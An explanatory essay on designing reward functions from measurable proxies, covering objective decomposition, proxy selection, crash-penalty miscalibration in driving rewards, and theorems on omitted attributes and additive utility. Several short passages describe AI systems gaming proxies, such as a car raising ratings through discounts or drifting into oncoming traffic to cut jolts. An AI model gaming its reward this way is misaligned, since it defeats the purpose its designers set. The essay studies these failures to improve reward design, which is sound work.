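# Measurable proxies for fundamental objectives: splitting the objective, substituting upstream causes, and combining diverse measures

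## Objectives, proxies and the three shortcomings

Reward design means turning what people want from an AI system into a number that training can increase. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A board game is easy to score, with one for a win and zero for anything else. Most practical tasks have no such obvious score. People want a taxi ride to be comfortable, or a tutoring program to leave its pupils better educated, but no instrument measures comfort or education directly. The designer therefore trains the system on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people want, such as journey times, accelerometer readings and customer ratings.

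In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) list three ways the search for proxies can go wrong and briefly suggest a remedy for each. If an objective has no measurable proxy, they advise splitting it into more concrete parts. If proxies exist but the designer cannot observe them during training, they advise substituting variables further up the chain of causes. If the system could raise the proxies without serving the objective, they advise adding more proxies until that becomes hard. Their vocabulary comes partly from reinforcement learning and partly from decision analysis, an older discipline that helps people choose when they have several aims.

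### A trip as a scored sequence

A self-driving car travelling from a suburb to an airport is in some state at each moment. The state includes the car's position and speed, the positions of the vehicles around it, and the colour of the next traffic light. The car then takes an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. Strictly, a policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions, so the car may act differently in the same state on two occasions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one trip.

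The reward function, R, takes a state, the action and the state that follows, and gives back a number. Adding those numbers over a whole trajectory τ yields the return:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

A policy π produces many different trips because traffic varies, so its overall score is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Nobody can observe that expectation directly, but the mean return over a sample of trips is an unbiased estimate of it. These definitions follow *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which leaves out discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. The paper treats discounting as an aid to learning rather than part of the task, at least where the task has a definite end, as a car trip does.

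Training searches for policies with a higher J. Any change to R can reorder the policies, and so change which one training finds. If R is bad, a stronger learning algorithm doesn't correct it and only finds the top policy in the wrong ranking more reliably.

A good R for driving is hard to write down. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to quantify each of these and combine them into one number. The right combination depends on whose interests count. Passengers, pedestrians, taxi firms and regulators all have a stake, and driving customs differ by region.

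### Fundamental and means objectives

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) defines an objective as something a person wants to achieve by making a decision. Its example is a summer vacation on which somebody hopes to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep the costs down. People rarely list their objectives this neatly. If asked for the objectives of the airport trip, they will mix things they want for their own sake with tips on driving.

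The decision analyst Ralph Keeney separated means objectives from fundamental objectives by asking why each item on the list is important. An item is a means objective if it matters because of some other objective, and a fundamental objective if it simply matters, at least for the decision at hand. Shi and Knox use the same procedure. For example, a passenger asks the car to avoid traffic. Traffic matters because it adds time, so the fundamental objective is to minimize time. Likewise, a request to drive smoothly leads to the objective of minimizing discomfort. They repeat the question until the fundamental objectives cover everything on the original list, some of which was already fundamental.

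The phrase "for the decision at hand" matters because an objective can be fundamental in one decision and a means in another. In Keeney's example, a regulator dealing with carbon monoxide might aim to reduce emissions, the concentration in the air, people's exposure, or the harm to their health. Each aim is a means to the next. Which one counts as fundamental depends on how much the regulator has the power to change, and a wider aim lets the regulator consider more tools. Likewise, a short trip is an end in the car's decisions but a means for the passenger's employer, who wants her at a meeting in another city.

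Rewarding a means objective is risky, because a system can achieve the means without achieving the end. A car that earns reward for avoiding traffic will take a long detour over empty roads and arrive late. Knox gives a simpler example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, where a system moves through a grid with one cell marked as the goal. If the system loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, its return is the negative of its travel time, so maximizing the return means arriving sooner. If it instead earns a point for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, the best policy is to step back and forth forever without arriving. Knox's rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

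Published work often breaks the rule. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and were confident that 13 of them rewarded heuristics for good driving alongside, or instead of, its results. One reward function penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its designers reported that this was partly why the car failed to find the best line.

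Fundamental objectives can also conflict with one another. Saving fuel discourages acceleration, for example, but a car sometimes has to accelerate to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that trading one fundamental objective against another at the correct weights can raise the overall value of the trip, whereas pushing hard on a heuristic can lower it. This argument holds only to the extent that the weights are correct, which is a separate problem discussed below.

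### Kinds of measure, and what makes a good one

Decision analysts call a measure of how far an objective has been achieved an attribute, and they distinguish three types. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) illustrates all three with a company choosing a site for a factory in Brazil. The company measured logistic costs in US dollars, which are a natural attribute because they are in general use and everybody interprets them the same way. The availability of skilled labour had no ready-made unit, so the analysts built a constructed attribute, a scale of descriptions running from plenty of skilled workers at similar plants nearby to a site where every new employee would need training. For the objective of obtaining planning permission, they used the number of months the authorities would take to process the application. This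 is a proxy attribute, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines as "an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective".

Franco and Montibeller recommend a direct measure over a proxy whenever a direct measure exists, and a natural measure over a constructed one if the natural one is clear enough. They add that when an objective has no direct measure, an analyst can often split it into sub-objectives that do, but they warn against splitting too far.

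Even a natural attribute involves a value judgment. Keeney's example is the objective of minimizing loss of life, which can reasonably be measured in deaths or in years of life lost. Counting deaths makes the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old equally bad. Counting years lost, about 66 for the child and 6 for the eighty-year-old, makes the child's death eleven times worse.

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say that any attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The airport trip illustrates each of these five properties.

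An unambiguous attribute has a clear relation to the consequences it describes, as the number of seconds from departure to arrival does. A log entry reading "traffic acceptable" is ambiguous. A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of possible consequences. A damage scale that stops at "dented bumper" is not comprehensive, because it gives a fatal crash and a parking scrape the same rating. Franco and Montibeller note that badly chosen end points also distort the trade-offs people make. A direct attribute describes the consequence itself as nearly as possible, so a count of collisions is more direct than a count of hard-braking events.

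To be operational, an attribute must rest on information that people can obtain in practice, and it must allow trade-offs against other objectives. Passenger ratings are operational for a taxi company but not in a simulator with no passengers. Lastly, an attribute is understandable if the people making the decision can grasp it and explain it to others. Most passengers could say what ten minutes are worth to them, but few could say what they would pay to reduce jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by two metres per second cubed.

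These properties trade off against each other, which causes much of the difficulty with proxies. The passenger's rating measures comfort more directly than jerk does, but it is less operational.

### From a list of wishes to a reward function

Designers of reward functions have mostly worked by trial and error. They write a formula, train a system on it, watch what the system does, and adjust the formula until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had worked this way, and Knox reports that 92 percent of 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had also designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. A formula tuned for one algorithm and one length of training may be wrong for another. Shi and Knox want a procedure that a non-expert could follow, and the steps of theirs come in a fixed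 order.

The designer first lists the task's objectives and reduces them to fundamental ones with Keeney's question. For each fundamental objective, the designer then derives one or more measurable proxies, which Shi and Knox call "outcome variables". They give the following examples for driving.

| What people ask for | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimize time | Trip duration, in seconds |
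| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimize cost | Trip cost, in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimize collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimize passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction, as a single number |

Shi and Knox call all of these proxies, which is a looser usage than in decision analysis. Trip duration is a natural and direct attribute of time and has few problems. Passenger satisfaction is a constructed scale. Only peak acceleration is a proxy in the strict sense, and it is the weakest entry in the table. A crash produces an enormous peak, but an emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces a smaller one. A car that never braked hard would score well until it met a situation that required hard braking. Peak acceleration would measure discomfort at least as well, since Knox and colleagues observe that high acceleration and jerk tend to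 make a ride unpleasant.

The list of candidates is now usually too long. Measuring each variable takes resources, and overlapping variables count the same harm twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both count damage to the car itself. So the designer selects a smaller set of reward terms. Shi and Knox provide an algorithm for making this selection using a map of causes and effects.

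The designer must still decide how much each term matters. Shi and Knox assume that the reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the value of one outcome variable over the trip and each w is its weight. They find the weights by asking people to compare invented trips. Suppose the only terms are time and money. Then only the ratio of the two weights has to be found, because doubling both doesn't change any comparison. Trip A takes 20 minutes and costs $12, while trip B takes 30 minutes and costs $6. A passenger who picks B values a minute at less than 60 cents, since she declined to pay $6 to save ten minutes. The next pair of trips might test a price of 30 cents per minute. Each answer rules out about half of the weights that were still possible, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ increases with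 the precision the designer demands.

Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another. Each question divides the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever answer the passenger gives. But if she misreads a question, her answer rules out the true weights, and no later answer will contradict it and expose the mistake. Shi and Knox do not discuss this drawback.

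The weighted sum is also an assumption. Franco and Montibeller allow such simple formulas when people can judge performance on one objective without regard to the others. A passenger who tolerates jolts on a ten-minute ride but not on a two-hour one does not meet that condition. Shi and Knox handle such cases by defining variables that include the interaction, such as jolts multiplied by duration, so that the formula can remain a weighted sum.

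### What it means to capture an objective

Shi and Knox link objectives to outcome variables by defining a set of outcome variables as capturing a fundamental objective if some operation on the measurements "sufficiently approximates our alignment to a fundamental objective". Let x₁, …, x_k be the measurements from one trip and let F be how well the trip achieved the objective. The set captures the objective if f(x₁, …, x_k) is close enough to F for some function f.

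Shi and Knox don't say how close the approximation has to be or over which trips it has to hold. The second gap seems more serious. A taxi company might have records of a million rides by human drivers in which peak jerk predicts passengers' complaints very well. But training a policy to reduce peak jerk will favor trips that score well on it, and these may be unlike any in the records. For example, a car that sways gently and continuously through every bend has little jerk but may still make its passenger ill, so peak jerk may not capture discomfort on the new trips.

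The definition also requires only that a suitable f exists, without specifying how to find it. Because the later steps allow only a weighted sum, a set of variables can meet the definition even when no weighted sum of those variables, untransformed, is suitable.

Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective can be captured by some set of measurable variables. Where that is false, they suggest that the designer consider redefining the objective. This is reasonable if the objective was unclear to begin with, but it is also the step where a designer can most easily replace what people wanted with what the instruments record. Asking again why the redefined objective is important gives some protection, since the answer should lead to the same underlying reason as before.

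Short of redefinition, they offer a table of difficulties and remedies, which runs as follows in other words.

| Difficulty | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nothing measurable stands in for the objective | Decompose it: split it into narrower sub-objectives, each of which does have a proxy |
| Proxies exist, but the designer cannot observe them while the system trains | Use variables that lie causally upstream of them and that the designer can observe by then |
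| The system can game the proxies | Make the set diverse enough that the only way to game every proxy at once is to behave much as the objective asks |

All three shortcomings can arise with a self-driving car that takes passengers to the airport. No instrument measures discomfort directly, so a designer might split it into jolts, noise and heat, which can each be measured. Passenger satisfaction can be measured, but the car learns in a simulator that has no passengers, so the designer might instead use jerk, which the simulator computes and which helps to cause dissatisfaction. A car that learns from star ratings might learn that handing out discounts raises them faster than driving well does. This is gaming, in the rough sense of raising the score without serving the purpose. The designer might then add motion data and the rate at which passengers come back.

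Shi and Knox's paper gives each remedy one line. They prove that their selection algorithm finds the minimum-cost set of terms, and they take the bound on the number of questions from existing work in optimization. They report no experiments, either training a system on a reward produced by the process or testing the process with the non-experts it is meant for, so evidence on whether the remedies work has to come from elsewhere.

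### Judging a reward by the order it gives

When nobody can measure the true objective, a remedy cannot be tested by comparing the proxy with it. Knox and colleagues use a weaker standard that needs no measurement. People find it hard to give a trip a consistent score, but they can often say at once which of two trips is better. A reward function passes if, for any two trips A and B, the people concerned rank A below B exactly when G(A) is less than G(B). A single pair on which the two orders differ shows a flaw, but it does not show how bad the flaw is unless people feel strongly about that pair.

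Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Which of the two is better should be obvious. They studied 10 of their 19 papers in depth and could calculate both returns for 9 of them. In 7 of those 9, the drive that ends in a crash earned more than staying parked, though one of the 7 came from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. They did no such calculation for the nine papers they didn't study in depth, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

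A small sum from Knox's lecture slides shows how this happens. The car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. It makes four steps of progress and then crashes:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = +3

The parked car earns a total of 0, which is less than 3, so training on this reward favours the crash. The formula is right to reward progress and penalise crashing, but the relative sizes are wrong. The problem gets worse with distance, because the reward for progress keeps adding up while the penalty applies only once. One of the published rewards in the review gave up to +1 per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than offset the collision penalty.

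Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 puts the pair in the right order, since 4 − 5 = −1. But real policies crash on some trips and arrive on others, and a reward function has to rank those mixtures too. Suppose the whole trip takes eight steps, so a safe arrival earns 8. A policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway has an expected return of 8p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/9. Under the repaired reward, driving therefore still scores higher than staying parked, even for a car that crashes on almost eight trips out of nine. The penalty would have to be 79,996 to put the break-even point at one crash in 10,000 trips.

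Knox therefore defines a perfectly aligned reward as one that matches people's ranking of probability distributions over outcomes as well as their ranking of single outcomes. His example assigns 10 to success, 0 to idling and −50 to a crash. These numbers rank the three outcomes correctly, but a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the 0 for idling.

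The two published rewards that had passed the crash-against-idle test failed this harder version. Knox and colleagues calculated, for each of the nine rewards, how many kilometres per collision would make driving as good as not driving. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would score at least as well as not driving. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the conclusion does not depend on its accuracy.

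One argument for the small penalties is that large ones can stop a car from learning. With a penalty of 80,000 points per crash, a car that has barely begun to learn will find that its best option is never to move, and it will learn nothing further. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would address it through the training process. The designer can start training from a policy that already drives passably, or begin with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The reward that describes the task should not depend on the car's skill, because people's view of a crash doesn't depend on it.

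The test can also reveal what a reward omits. A formula that counts only progress and collisions gives the same return to a smooth ride and a violent one, provided both arrive, but any passenger can say which she preferred. She can rank the rides even if nobody has measured her comfort, so comparing her ranking with the reward's can check proxies for comfort. The test requires people to agree on the ranking. If the passenger wants speed and the pedestrian at the crossing wants caution, the reward has no single ranking to match until somebody decides how much weight to give each of them.

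## Splitting an objective that has no measure: how it is done and what it assumes

The designer of the airport car wants it to minimize passenger discomfort, which no instrument measures. Shi and Knox advise splitting such an objective into parts that do have proxies, but they don't say how to find the parts. They combine the resulting measures in a weighted sum and fit the weights to people's preferences, without checking whether a sum suits those preferences. Decision analysts have developed methods for finding the parts and making that check, but for people rather than machines.

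### Asking what discomfort consists of

The result depends on which question the designer asks. The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions that the decision analysts Clemen and Reilly use to organize objectives. A passenger might answer them as follows.

| Question | Answer for "minimize passenger discomfort" | What the answer gives |
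|---|---|---|
| Why is that important? | It simply is, on this trip | A more fundamental objective, if there is one |
| How can this be achieved? | Brake earlier, leave bigger gaps, take quieter roads | Means objectives |
| What do you mean by that? | Fewer jolts, less noise, less fear, less nausea | Parts of the objective |
| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | A good experience of the trip | A wider objective |

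To split the objective, the designer should ask "What do you mean by that?" This is easy to confuse with "How can this be achieved?" because both questions lead from something vague to something concrete. The first identifies parts of the objective, while the second identifies means to it. Fewer jolts, for example, are part of a comfortable ride, whereas braking earlier is a way to achieve one. One way to tell parts from means is to imagine one item improving while everything else on the list stays the same. The passenger is more comfortable if only the jolts lessen, but not if the car brakes earlier and the jolts, noise, fear and nausea stay the same.

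Project managers often ask "why" and "how" as a pair. Youker (2001), in *Defining the Hierarchy of Project Objectives*, traces the pair to a means-end chain that March and Simon described in 1958. His example runs from a $10 million contract to a new power plant, then to the power it produces, then to higher industrial production. Each step causes the next, so following the chain back from industrial production doesn't show what industrial production consists of.

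The textbook chapter *Systems Analysis* has an example of each kind of answer. It turns "better traffic safety" into measurable criteria, including casualties per year, accidents per year and damage costs. It also describes a Dutch politician in the 1990s who wanted to make helmets compulsory for riders of motorized cycles. Helmets are one answer to how riders could be safer, but a system rewarded for every helmet worn would do nothing about drunken riding or souped-up machines, which the chapter lists among the possible causes of the accidents.

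The parts should also not overlap. The National Fund's *Navigate the Systems Change Toolbox*, a guide for organizations, says that lower-level objectives should be mutually exclusive and together describe the objective above them. Casualties and accidents overlap, since a crash that injures somebody adds to both counts. Jolts and fear don't, even though hard braking causes both, because being thrown forward and being frightened are separate harms.

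The designer keeps splitting until each part has a measure. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* gives this as the standard stopping rule in decision analysis. An accelerometer can record jolts, as peak jerk, and the slow swaying that makes people sick. A microphone measures noise in decibels. No instrument measures fear, so the designer asks again what the passenger means. She might say that she expects the car to hit something, or that she can't tell what it is about to do. Only the first fear has even a rough measure, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit the vehicle in front if neither changed speed.

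Once an objective has been split, choosing a measure for each part requires evidence about cause and effect. A passenger can decide by thinking whether fear is part of what she means by discomfort, but it takes evidence to establish whether a short gap to the next vehicle frightens her. The measures are therefore still proxies, but splitting replaces one proxy for something vague with several for narrower things, each of which may be easier to check.

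Finally, the designer either combines the parts into a single discomfort score or gives each part its own term in the reward. The procedure works only if the list of parts is complete, the designer knows how the parts combine, and every branch ends in something measurable.

### When the list leaves something out

Bond and colleagues found in experiments that people often leave out things they care about when they list their objectives. A missing item might make little difference if a person used the list only to compare three holidays. But a trained system searches much more widely, and it can improve its score by sacrificing whatever the list omits.

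Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each thing a person cares about. For the car ride, the numbers might measure smoothness, quiet, a settled stomach and peace of mind. The person's utility, U, is continuous and rises with each number. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with each number. Once C(s) = 0, raising one number therefore requires lowering another. Each number also has a minimum, b.

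The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy is continuous and rises when any attribute it includes increases. The system then changes the world gradually, staying within what is possible, until the proxy is as high as it can be. The theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

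The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy omits peace of mind, and peace of mind is still above its floor in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, because C rises with peace of mind, and the system could use the freed budget to increase smoothness a little. The proxy counts the extra smoothness but doesn't count the lost peace of mind, so the new state would score higher. The final state was therefore not the highest-scoring one, which contradicts the assumption that the system had finished.

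A car could make this exchange on a winding road. Drifting into the oncoming lane to straighten every bend reduces the sideways forces on the passenger, which improves the scores for jolts and nausea. If the reward omits fear and no other term penalizes the manoeuvre, the car increases its reward by doing this as much as the road allows.

The theorem assumes that some exchange of this kind is always available. In practice, driving gently often reduces both jolts and fear, and over that range the car gains nothing by frightening anyone. An omitted attribute is also safe if it doesn't compete with the listed ones. The assumption becomes more plausible as optimization continues, because once a system has made every improvement that requires no trade, it can improve further only by trading. The theorem does not specify how soon that happens.

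It also doesn't imply that the final state is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. They give a separate condition that guarantees a bad final state. Ignoring the floors, the set of all states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u must be compact for every value of u. A compact set of states includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or has a utility below u.

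If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, and any proxy of the kind described, optimization pushes utility to u or below as long as at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score, by compactness. From there, the system can lower the omitted attribute and raise a listed one, which raises the score further. The states that score highest on the proxy are therefore worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails whenever the condition does.

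Diminishing returns are one reason the condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the budget the extra amount uses. They show that the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and that each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum.

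Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than community well-being. In a simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It also eventually fell when any other pair of attributes was used as the proxy. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, reached when all four attributes are 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

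### How bad an omission has to be

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the theorem about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. His main example has only two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The value of a state is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state splits the budget evenly. Then 2ˣ = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a value of about 6.64.

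Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. The system reduces y to zero, where it still uses up 2⁰ = 1 of the budget. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x ≈ 4.25 and the state is worth about 4.25. Whether anybody should regret this depends on where the system started:

| Start | Value at start | Value after maximizing x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

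From the start at (2, 2), value can also rise before it falls. The system might first use the rest of the budget to raise x from 2 to 4 without changing y, which brings the value to 6. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and adding the last quarter of a unit to x reduces y from 2 to 0. The whole route gains only 0.25, whereas stopping at (4, 2) would have gained 2.

Neth first objects that the compactness condition is too weak. It holds in this example, yet optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) improves the outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show only that optimization would do great harm if some floor were low enough. Here the floor is zero, which stops the system from reducing y any further.

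Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some number m, then the set of states worth at least m includes every state with C(s) ≤ 0. Those states extend infinitely downward, so the set is not compact. He illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and maximizing x does the same kind of damage, but the compactness condition fails. This objection matters for the car, since there is presumably a limit to how uncomfortable one ride can be.

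In place of compactness he proposes two conditions, which take the floors as they really are:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to the best state, because it reduces every omitted feature to its minimum. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually leads to a state worse than the starting point. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the system starts, because the best state has y ≈ 3.32, which is above the minimum. The best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the system starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not if it starts at (2, 2), which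 is worth 4.

Neither condition has to hold. In another of Neth's examples, value is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. If neither x nor y can fall below zero, the system sets y to 5 and x to 0, which gives a value of 10. Leaving x out of the proxy does no harm here, since 10 is the highest value possible: a unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x and counts the same toward the limit.

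Neth measures the loss from an omission in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the value of the best state minus the value of the state that maximizes the proxy, which here is 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40. The actual proxy loss uses the value of the starting point in place of the value of the best state, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Discovering and maximizing the true value would be better than maximizing the proxy if the resources required were worth less than 2.40 in the same units.

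Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not numbers, so a designer can apply it by asking a passenger whether she would prefer an ordinary ride to one that was as frightening as a ride can be but perfect in every other way. If she prefers the ordinary ride, fear has to be on the list. This works only for parts that somebody has already thought of, so it is better at testing whether a part can be deleted than at finding parts that are missing.

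Actual Balance also comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. It states that reducing a feature to its floor would make things worse than they are now, and according to the theorem, optimization does reduce it to its floor. The argument therefore depends mostly on the theorem's assumptions that an exchange is always available and that the system optimizes to the end. Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run, and he considers changing the proxy or stopping early as responses.

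Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show which attributes to include when the list has to be incomplete. Suppose the system wastes nothing, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and applies the true utility function with the omitted attributes held at their present levels, then any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. In the example with x and y, the attribute with the higher sensitivity is whichever is currently lower, because increasing it takes fewer resources. At (1, 3), x is a good proxy, but it becomes a bad one once it has overtaken y, so a list that was right at the start of training may be wrong later.

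### Whether the parts add up

Even a complete list can give the wrong ranking if the designer combines the parts badly. Shi and Knox support their weighted sum by citing earlier work arguing that linear rewards are computationally necessary and generally sufficient, and their own method of finding the weights only makes sense for a linear formula. These are mostly reasons of convenience. A sum matches what a passenger wants only if her preferences meet certain conditions, which decision analysts have worked out. Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard account in a 1976 textbook, and Keeney's *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) states the main conditions and applies them to a company.

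The condition for ranking outcomes that are certain is preferential independence. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of combinations of those two does not depend on the levels of the others. When there are at least three attributes and every pair meets this condition, some sum of the form v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ranks all such outcomes correctly. Each v can be a curve, so the tenth jolt may count for more than the first.

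Nausea can break the condition. Suppose a passenger can choose between a jolty but quiet ride and a smooth but noisy one. Jolts add 3 points of discomfort and noise adds 4. Nausea adds 10 and doubles the discomfort from jolts. She therefore prefers the jolty ride when she isn't nauseated (3 points against 4) and the smooth one when she is (16 against 14).

| | Jolty but quiet | Smooth but noisy |
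|---|---|---|
| She feels well | 3 | 4 |
| She feels sick | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

When the passenger is well, she prefers the quiet but jolty ride, and when she is sick, she prefers the smooth but noisy one. A sum of separate discomfort scores for jolts, noise and nausea can't reproduce this, because her nausea adds the same amount to both rides and so can't change which has the lower total. Changing the weights or rescaling each variable separately doesn't help. A designer who adds the scores gets 13 for the jolty ride and 14 for the noisy one, and so gives the sick passenger the ride she likes less. Adding a variable for jolts multiplied by nausea would fix the formula, but somebody has to notice the interaction first.

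Keeney found a similar interaction at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering consultancy that wanted to quantify its objectives. Its planners first thought of splitting pay rises into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates to become associates. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firm's affiliates, found that this violated preferential independence. It seemed reasonable to give up more of the company's retained earnings to bring the candidates' rises up to a comparable level when the senior groups were getting large rises than when everybody else was getting little. Fairness between the groups mattered, and it could not be judged from any one group's pay alone.

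The planners dealt with this by undoing the split. They put a single attribute for base pay back on the list and trusted themselves to keep fairness in mind when they judged it. A human committee can do that, but a training algorithm uses only the number, so merging the attributes for an AI system would drop fairness altogether.

As with the crash penalties, a sum that ranks single trips correctly may still rank policies wrongly. Suppose car A is both jolty and noisy on half its trips and smooth and quiet on the rest. Car B is jolty but quiet on half its trips and noisy but smooth on the rest. Each car is jolty half the time and noisy half the time, so any reward that adds a score for jolts to a score for noise gives both cars the same expected return, whatever the weights. Many passengers would prefer car B because its rides are never both jolty and noisy.

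A passenger who is always indifferent in such cases satisfies additive independence. Her preferences between gambles depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, not on which levels occur together. Reinforcement learning with a weighted-sum reward relies on this condition, because it ranks gambles by the expected value of a sum. Shi and Knox's procedure cannot check the condition, because they ask people to compare only individual trips, not gambles over trips. A set of weights could therefore fit a passenger's answers perfectly and still rank cars A and B in the wrong order.

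Keeney uses a theorem that allows a little more freedom. It needs a weaker property called utility independence. An attribute has this property if a person's preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Suppose there are at least three attributes, one of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair containing that attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the person's utility has one of only two forms. It is either a sum,

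u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or a product,

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst, and k describes how the attributes interact. If the sum is correct, the constants k₁ to kₙ must add up to 1, because having everything at its best has a utility of 1.

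Nair's answers showed which form applied to Woodward-Clyde. Keeney asked him to imagine the firm with retained earnings at their best level and the other nine attributes at their worst. He then asked Nair to compare this with a gamble that would put all ten attributes at either their best or their worst levels, and to say what chance of the best outcome would make the two equally attractive. Nair settled on 0.67, which became the constant for retained earnings. Keeney derived the other constants from Nair's comparisons between pairs of attributes. For example, Nair valued raising retained earnings from nothing to 3 percent of fees as much as taking growth in the retirement plan from its worst level to its best. On his scale, 3 percent had a utility of 0.66, so the retirement plan's constant was 0.66 × 0.67, or about 0.44.

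The ten constants added up to 4.505, which ruled out an additive formula. Adding did not fit because high retained earnings would let the firm take care of most of its other problems, so one good attribute largely made up for bad ones. Nair's figure also depended on the period he considered. It was 0.75 for a single year and 0.67 for averages over three years, since the firm could tolerate one lopsided year more easily than several.

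The same paper describes a more common mistake, which the firm's planning committee made in 1972. The committee assumed a weighted sum and chose the weights without considering the range of each attribute. For the car, "noise matters twice as much as jolts" has no definite meaning without saying how much noise and how severe a jolt. The weight of an attribute should reflect the value of moving it from one stated level to another, which is why Keeney named the levels in his questions to Nair.

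### When a part has no measure

Some branches may never end in anything measurable. Shi and Knox mention "maximize happiness" as an objective that nobody can measure directly. Splitting it might give contentment, a sense of purpose and good company, which are hardly easier to measure. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with fear, where the designer found a rough measure for the fear of hitting something but none for the passenger's unease at not knowing what the car will do next.

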